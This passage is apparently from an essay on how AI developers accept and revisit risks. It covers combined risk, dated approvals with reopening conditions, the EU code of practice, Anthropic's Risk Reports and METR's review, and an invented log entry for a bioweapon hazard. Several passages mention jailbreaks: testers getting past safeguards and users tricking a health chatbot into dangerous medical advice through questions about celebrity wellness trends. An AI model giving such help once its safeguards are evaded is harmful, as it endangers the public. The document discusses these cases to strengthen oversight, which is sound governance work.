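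Even with the precaution, Anthropic accepted whatever danger remained after the filters when it released Opus 4, and it had no sound estimate of that danger either. The approach also requires a safeguard that can contain the ability the model might have. If none exists, a developer that assumes the ability is present has to withhold the model. Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so nobody outside the company had to agree.

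### Many accepted risks at once

Executives can make a sensible decision about each hazard and still accept too much in total. Suppose that a developer accepts 50 separate hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious mishap in the next year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one mishap is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

An executive who would accept a 1% risk from one hazard might not accept a combined risk of 39%, but nobody will ask about the combined risk if every form covers a single hazard. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' safety frameworks mostly address acceptance one risk at a time. The frameworks often omit combined risk and the criteria for accepting it, or leave them implicit.

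AI hazards are also unlikely to be independent. A universal jailbreak could defeat the safeguards against many kinds of misuse at once. In the extreme case, all 50 mishaps have the same cause, so each year there is a 1% chance that all of them happen and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of mishaps is 0.5 a year whether they are independent or share a cause, but an insurer or a government would probably care a great deal about the difference.

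Established methods for accepting risk don't transfer easily to frontier AI. Engineers can weight each risk and add them up, but deaths, discrimination and lost trust have no obvious common unit. Engineers can also accept a higher risk in one place if they reduce risk by at least as much elsewhere. An AI developer that followed this rule might relax its hacking filters after tightening its biology filters. The total risk could stay the same while hospital patients became less safe because of cyberattacks.

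Koopman and Widen report that the car industry tends to call a vehicle safe if no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks together. Koopman and Widen also warn against relying on the total alone. In their hypothetical example, a technology halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and pedestrians could reasonably object. An AI developer should therefore record both the combined risk and who would bear it.

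### When a signature is legitimate

One argument for allowing people to accept risks under deep uncertainty is that withholding a model also does harm. Hospitals, for example, would miss software flaws that the model could have helped them find and repair. If developers had to measure every serious risk before release, they might never release a useful model. People also accept poorly understood risks in other fields, as volunteers do in the first human trial of a drug. Whoever signs the acceptance at least has to explain the decision if it goes wrong.

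The comparison with volunteers has a weakness, because volunteers accept a risk to themselves, while an AI executive accepts a risk mainly to other people and the company earns money from the release. The Air Force partly addresses this problem through a users' representative, who can block High and Serious risks because, as Forbes explains, the users are exposed to them. Hospital patients have no such representative at an AI company. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, a public regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

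Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety documents that rubber-stamp a decision. An executive's acceptance of risk is hard to distinguish from paper safety if the executive would have signed whatever the tests found. Unlike the officials who approved the Nimrod's safety case, an AI executive could read every page and still be rubber-stamping the release if no test result could have changed the launch date.

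One way to tell whether the executive's acceptance of the risk is more than a formality is to ask, before the tests, which results would stop the release. A good answer might be that the release will not go ahead if a tester gets working attack code within 100 hours. The executive doesn't need a probability to keep that promise, and other people can check whether it was kept. But the patients still have no say. When a risk falls on thousands of people who get little benefit from the product, there is a good case for requiring the agreement of someone outside the company.

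The fifth step is therefore correct about closure, because accepting the risk of the hospital attack, even carefully, doesn't measure it. But it doesn't follow that releasing the model is irresponsible. If the company releases it, the log should list the name of the person who accepted the risk, the probability as "unknown" and the hazard's status as "open".

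## Dated approvals with conditions for reopening

If the hospital hazard stays open after release, someone has to decide when to review it again. A developer can approve one version of the model, for one kind of use, until a stated date. It can also list reopening conditions, which are observations that would return the hazard to active work before that date. The US Air Force's interim acceptance of a High risk is a rough precedent, and that acceptance typically lasts several days.

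An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. Suppose that an approval runs for T days and attackers discover a weakness on a random day in that period. If the developer notices only at the renewal review, the weakness stays open for T/2 days on average. If reopening conditions catch a share d of weaknesses immediately, the average falls to:

(1 − d) × T/2

For a 90-day approval and a d of 60%, the formula gives 18 days. Permanent closure sets no limit. The formula assumes that the renewal review finds whatever the conditions missed, which is optimistic when criminals keep a weakness secret.

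### Measurements that can show a claim to be false

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators to keep checking a safety argument after a vehicle goes on the road. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, whether or not the vehicle has hurt anyone.

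For example, a company might claim that its car detects pedestrians in time to stop. It could count how often the car first detects a pedestrian when it is too close to stop. If this happens more often than the company claimed, the argument has failed, even if every pedestrian stepped out of the way. Counting collisions would reveal the same fault only after people had been in danger for longer.

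The drone company could do this for its charging circuit. The company claims that the circuit fails in less than one overcharge in 1,000, and each drone can record every overcharge and whether the circuit tripped. Over 500 overcharges in service, the company should expect an average of at most 0.5 failures. If it finds three, the claim is probably wrong, because a circuit with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail three or more times in 500 overcharges only about 1.4% of the time.

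*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) applies these indicators to AI models. Companies in other industries usually write a safety case before a system goes into use and seldom revise it, partly because revision is slow and expensive. Cârlan and colleagues propose software that does some of the work. In outline:

1. The developer sets out the safety argument as a set of claims, each with its evidence.
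2. It links every claim to the things the claim depends on, such as a model version or a test result, and to one or more indicators.
3. Software watches for changes in those things and for indicators that cross their thresholds.
4. When it finds one, it flags the affected claims, and people decide whether the argument still holds.

Their worked example concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the method would suit the hospital entry. If the argument depends on tests in which model 4.1 had no tools for running code, the software should flag the argument as soon as an engineer adds such a tool.

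Feakins and colleagues would regard most of this as ordinary good practice. They describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system, and they cite a 2008 warning about safety cases that become "shelf-ware". Software can help by showing that a premise has changed. It helps much less with a hazard that nobody included in the argument, because there is no claim to flag.

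### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns some of these ideas into written duties. CSET explains that the code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market.

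The report must justify the developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. It must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold, which amount to reopening conditions.

| Trigger | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification | Repeat the full risk assessment and update the Model Report | A reasonable time, or before release if the cause is a deliberate change to the model |
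| Six months since the last report, for the developer's most capable models | Send the AI Office an updated Model Report | Every six months, with exceptions |
| Reasonable grounds to doubt the company's overall safety framework, or 12 months since the model went on the market | Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it | Whichever comes first |
| Trigger points that the developer chooses, based for example on time, training computation or user access | Run lighter tests of the model | At each point |

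Grounds for updating a Model Report include a listed condition coming true, a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate.

A developer can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the current model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or if the current model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. The last exception is a weakness because people keep learning new ways to use an unchanged model. The duty to respond to new evidence partly makes up for this, but only if someone finds the evidence without a scheduled review.

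To make such findings more likely, the code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer. The evaluators get both the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The dates in the code are much firmer than its other triggers, because two companies could see the same incident and disagree about whether it "materially" undermined their reports. The code does require measurable risk tiers for the main risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer could use these tiers to set numerical conditions for reopening, but it would choose the numbers itself.

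### Anthropic's risk reports and an outside check

Anthropic chose a numerical condition for one of its hazards, and outsiders have since examined how the company applied it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

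Anthropic must do an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

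The numerical condition concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two overall.

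METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

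In the same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

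This is a fairly good result for outside review. Readers of the public report could not have known that the company's private estimate was so close to two. But METR may not have caused the change of position, since Anthropic was already preparing investors for it.

The episode also shows how hard it is to use a threshold when the measurement is uncertain. METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the rate of progress at about twice the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3. If Anthropic had to prove that it had passed two, it could wait a long time, because the range extends well below two, but if it had to rule this out, it would already have failed. A reopening condition for a severe hazard should therefore specify which standard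 applies, and the second is safer.

Outside review came late, 83 days after the August report and 113 days after the date the report covered. It was also hard for others to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. A company that shows a reviewer more evidence may have to restrict more of what the reviewer publishes.

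The policy's rule on when review is required has a more serious fault. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and its public report omits important information. A company that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold therefore avoids the review most likely to correct the mistake. The Trust can ask for a review in any case, and METR's assessment went ahead even though Anthropic had not announced that a model had crossed the threshold, but neither is as dependable as a fixed rule.

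Crossing a threshold also needs to have a consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the policy revision that introduced Risk Reports also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, although the company did not lower its existing safeguards. Crossing the research threshold now leads to more scrutiny and security work but doesn't automatically stop a release.

### Identifiers for hazards

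A Risk Report covers many models and hazards, so one hazard can be hard to follow from report to report. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, would give each AI hazard a permanent number, modeled on the CVE numbers that programmers use for security flaws. In an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, the letters stand for "AI Safety Hazard", and the digits give the year of discovery and a running count.

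The number would appear in a system card with a hazard log, a description of the safeguards against each hazard, and a history of changes. Because software could read the card, a company could automatically block a release if a hazard had no mitigation status or if someone had restored an older version of a safeguard.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues give an example in which users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company assigns the problem the number ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes a new version of the card. Readers can compare the two versions to see what the company changed and why.

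This would solve a problem with current system cards, which may omit weaknesses listed in earlier cards. But the example leaves out how often the repaired chatbot still fails, who accepted that risk and when anyone will check again. The proposal also has no central office to issue numbers, so each company would assign its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that this could cause overlaps and confusion.

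### A worked entry

The following entry combines these ideas. The company, the model and all the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ASH-2027-0004 |
| Hazard | The model can give a novice material help with a biological weapon |
| Mishap | A novice uses that help in an attack, and people die |
| Version | Model 4.1 with filter 7; the company keeps the weights private |
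| Access | Chat product for verified adults; no fine-tuning and no tools that run code |
| Safeguards | Refusal training; filters on requests and answers; suspension of accounts that keep sending suspicious requests |
| Ability without safeguards | Tests could not rule out material help |
| Test result | No materially helpful answer to 6,000 test requests, which puts the failure rate below 1 in 2,000 at 95% confidence; 20 specialists worked for 2,000 hours in total and found no general way past the safeguards |
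| Remaining uncertainty | Probability of an attack unknown; attackers may use methods that the testers did not try |
| Risk level | High, because nobody can justify a lower rating |
| Accepted by | The company's chief executive, with the agreement of a national health agency, on 11 January 2027 |
| Status | Approved until 11 April 2027, or until the version or access changes |
| Reopening condition 1 | Two independent biologists confirm that at least one answer gave a user material help |
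| Reopening condition 2 | An outside tester finds a general way past the safeguards in under 500 hours |
| Reopening condition 3 | The filters miss more than 20 of the 1,000 planted requests in a weekly check |
| Action on reopening | Within 24 hours, block detailed biology answers for everyone except vetted researchers, and tell both acceptors |

The bound in the test result comes from the rule of three and applies only to requests like those tested. It is far too loose to show that an attack is unlikely. The risk therefore stays at High in the entry, and the acceptors decide whether the benefits justify a 90-day release.

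Condition 2 sets a limit on effort because testers usually get past a model's safeguards eventually. If every success reopened the entry, however long it took, the entry might stay open permanently. The company would still repair a weakness that took 700 hours to find, and would consider it at the next renewal. The 500-hour limit is a judgment, and a company that wanted to avoid reopening the entry could set it at 50.

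The planted requests in condition 3 are harmless stand-ins that the filters should block. When the company approved the release, the filters missed about 10 in 1,000. If that rate holds, chance alone will push the number of misses above 20 in about 0.15% of weekly checks, or roughly once in 13 years. If the rate rises to 30 in 1,000, a single check has about a 97% chance of revealing it.

Staff should plant these requests in every kind of traffic. The Next Web reported an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. A weekly check of contractor traffic would almost certainly have revealed it within days.

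### A discovery in February

On 22 February, 42 days into the approval, an outside tester reports a general way past the safeguards after 60 hours of work. This meets condition 2, and the log entry then changes in several steps:

1. The status becomes "Reopened". By the next day, the company has blocked detailed biology answers for ordinary users and told the chief executive and the health agency.
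2. Staff search stored conversations for the same method and find it in 14 accounts. Two biologists read the answers and agree that none gave material help, so condition 1 has not been met.
3. The version field shows that model 4.0 also uses filter 7. The company reopens that model's entry too.
4. Engineers build filter 8. The January result does not cover it, so testers repeat the 6,000 requests and add 300 that use the new method. None succeeds. For the new method alone, the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100.
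5. On 15 March the chief executive and the health agency approve the new version for 45 days. They choose a shorter period because the January tests had made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

The company had listed the hazard and the system had not changed, so this discovery shows that the company had underrated the risk. The January approval was still useful because it recorded how much effort the safeguards had resisted, so everyone could see which part of the claim had failed. The company had also agreed what to do before it knew how much the interruption would cost. Without an agreed number, managers could have treated the tester's report as one more bug to fix in the next release.

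If the company wanted to add a tool that runs code, the approval would lapse and the new version would need its own approval. If someone found a hazard missing from the log, none of these three conditions would apply, and the company would have to open a new entry.

### Objections to keeping hazards open

On a large project, urgent work could get lost in a log where nothing closes. If a company reviews 2,000 entries every three months, it does 8,000 reviews a year, or 32 each working day, and reviewers would soon stop reading carefully. The company can cut this to about eight a day by reviewing the 40 most severe hazards quarterly and the rest once a year. It can also close tasks without closing hazards. For example, it can remove "Install filter 8" from the list of work while the weapons entry stays under approval until a stated date. Engineers can then sort the log by expiry date to see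 what comes next.

The objection that some harms leave no signal is harder to answer. Criminals don't report the help they get, and a filter's records don't show the harmful answers it missed, because it would have blocked any it recognized. Planted requests and outside testers give independent evidence, and a company can search old conversations again whenever it builds a better filter. But these methods find only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to look for. An expiry date at least forces another search, though that search could still miss a well-hidden harm.

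Reopening is also useless if the first failure is the catastrophe, so the best conditions are ones that come true before anyone is harmed. Conditions 2 and 3 of the worked entry qualify, since a tester's success or a weaker filter can give warning before an attack. Condition 1 may come too late, and if an attacker succeeds with a method that no tester found, there may be no warning at all. Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the original argument right remains paramount, especially for the most severe risks. A company should therefore hesitate to release the model if its decision depends on having reopening conditions.

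For a model with public weights, the objection is mostly right, because the company can't recall other people's copies. It can still warn health agencies and help others prepare, which may reduce the harm. These measures are much weaker than withdrawing access, so a 90-day approval makes no sense, and the decision to publish weights has to rest on evidence that will still be adequate years later.

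Finally, companies may renew approvals by habit. NASA waived the launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings for six flights in a row, and each waiver made the next one look more normal. Long paperwork can make this worse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the August report's candor but describes having to read another 186 pages. Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review of compliance about once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were sound, so a habitual renewal with complete paperwork would pass.

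Some rules make it less likely that approvals are renewed out of habit. Access can end automatically on the expiry date unless someone signs a renewal, the signers can require new test results rather than old ones with a new date, and someone outside the company can have the power to refuse. These rules work only if the company is willing to lose sales when an approval lapses. If a developer has renewed 30 approvals and never let one lapse, its safeguards may be excellent, or its executives may have stopped considering refusal. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind the renewals to tell which.
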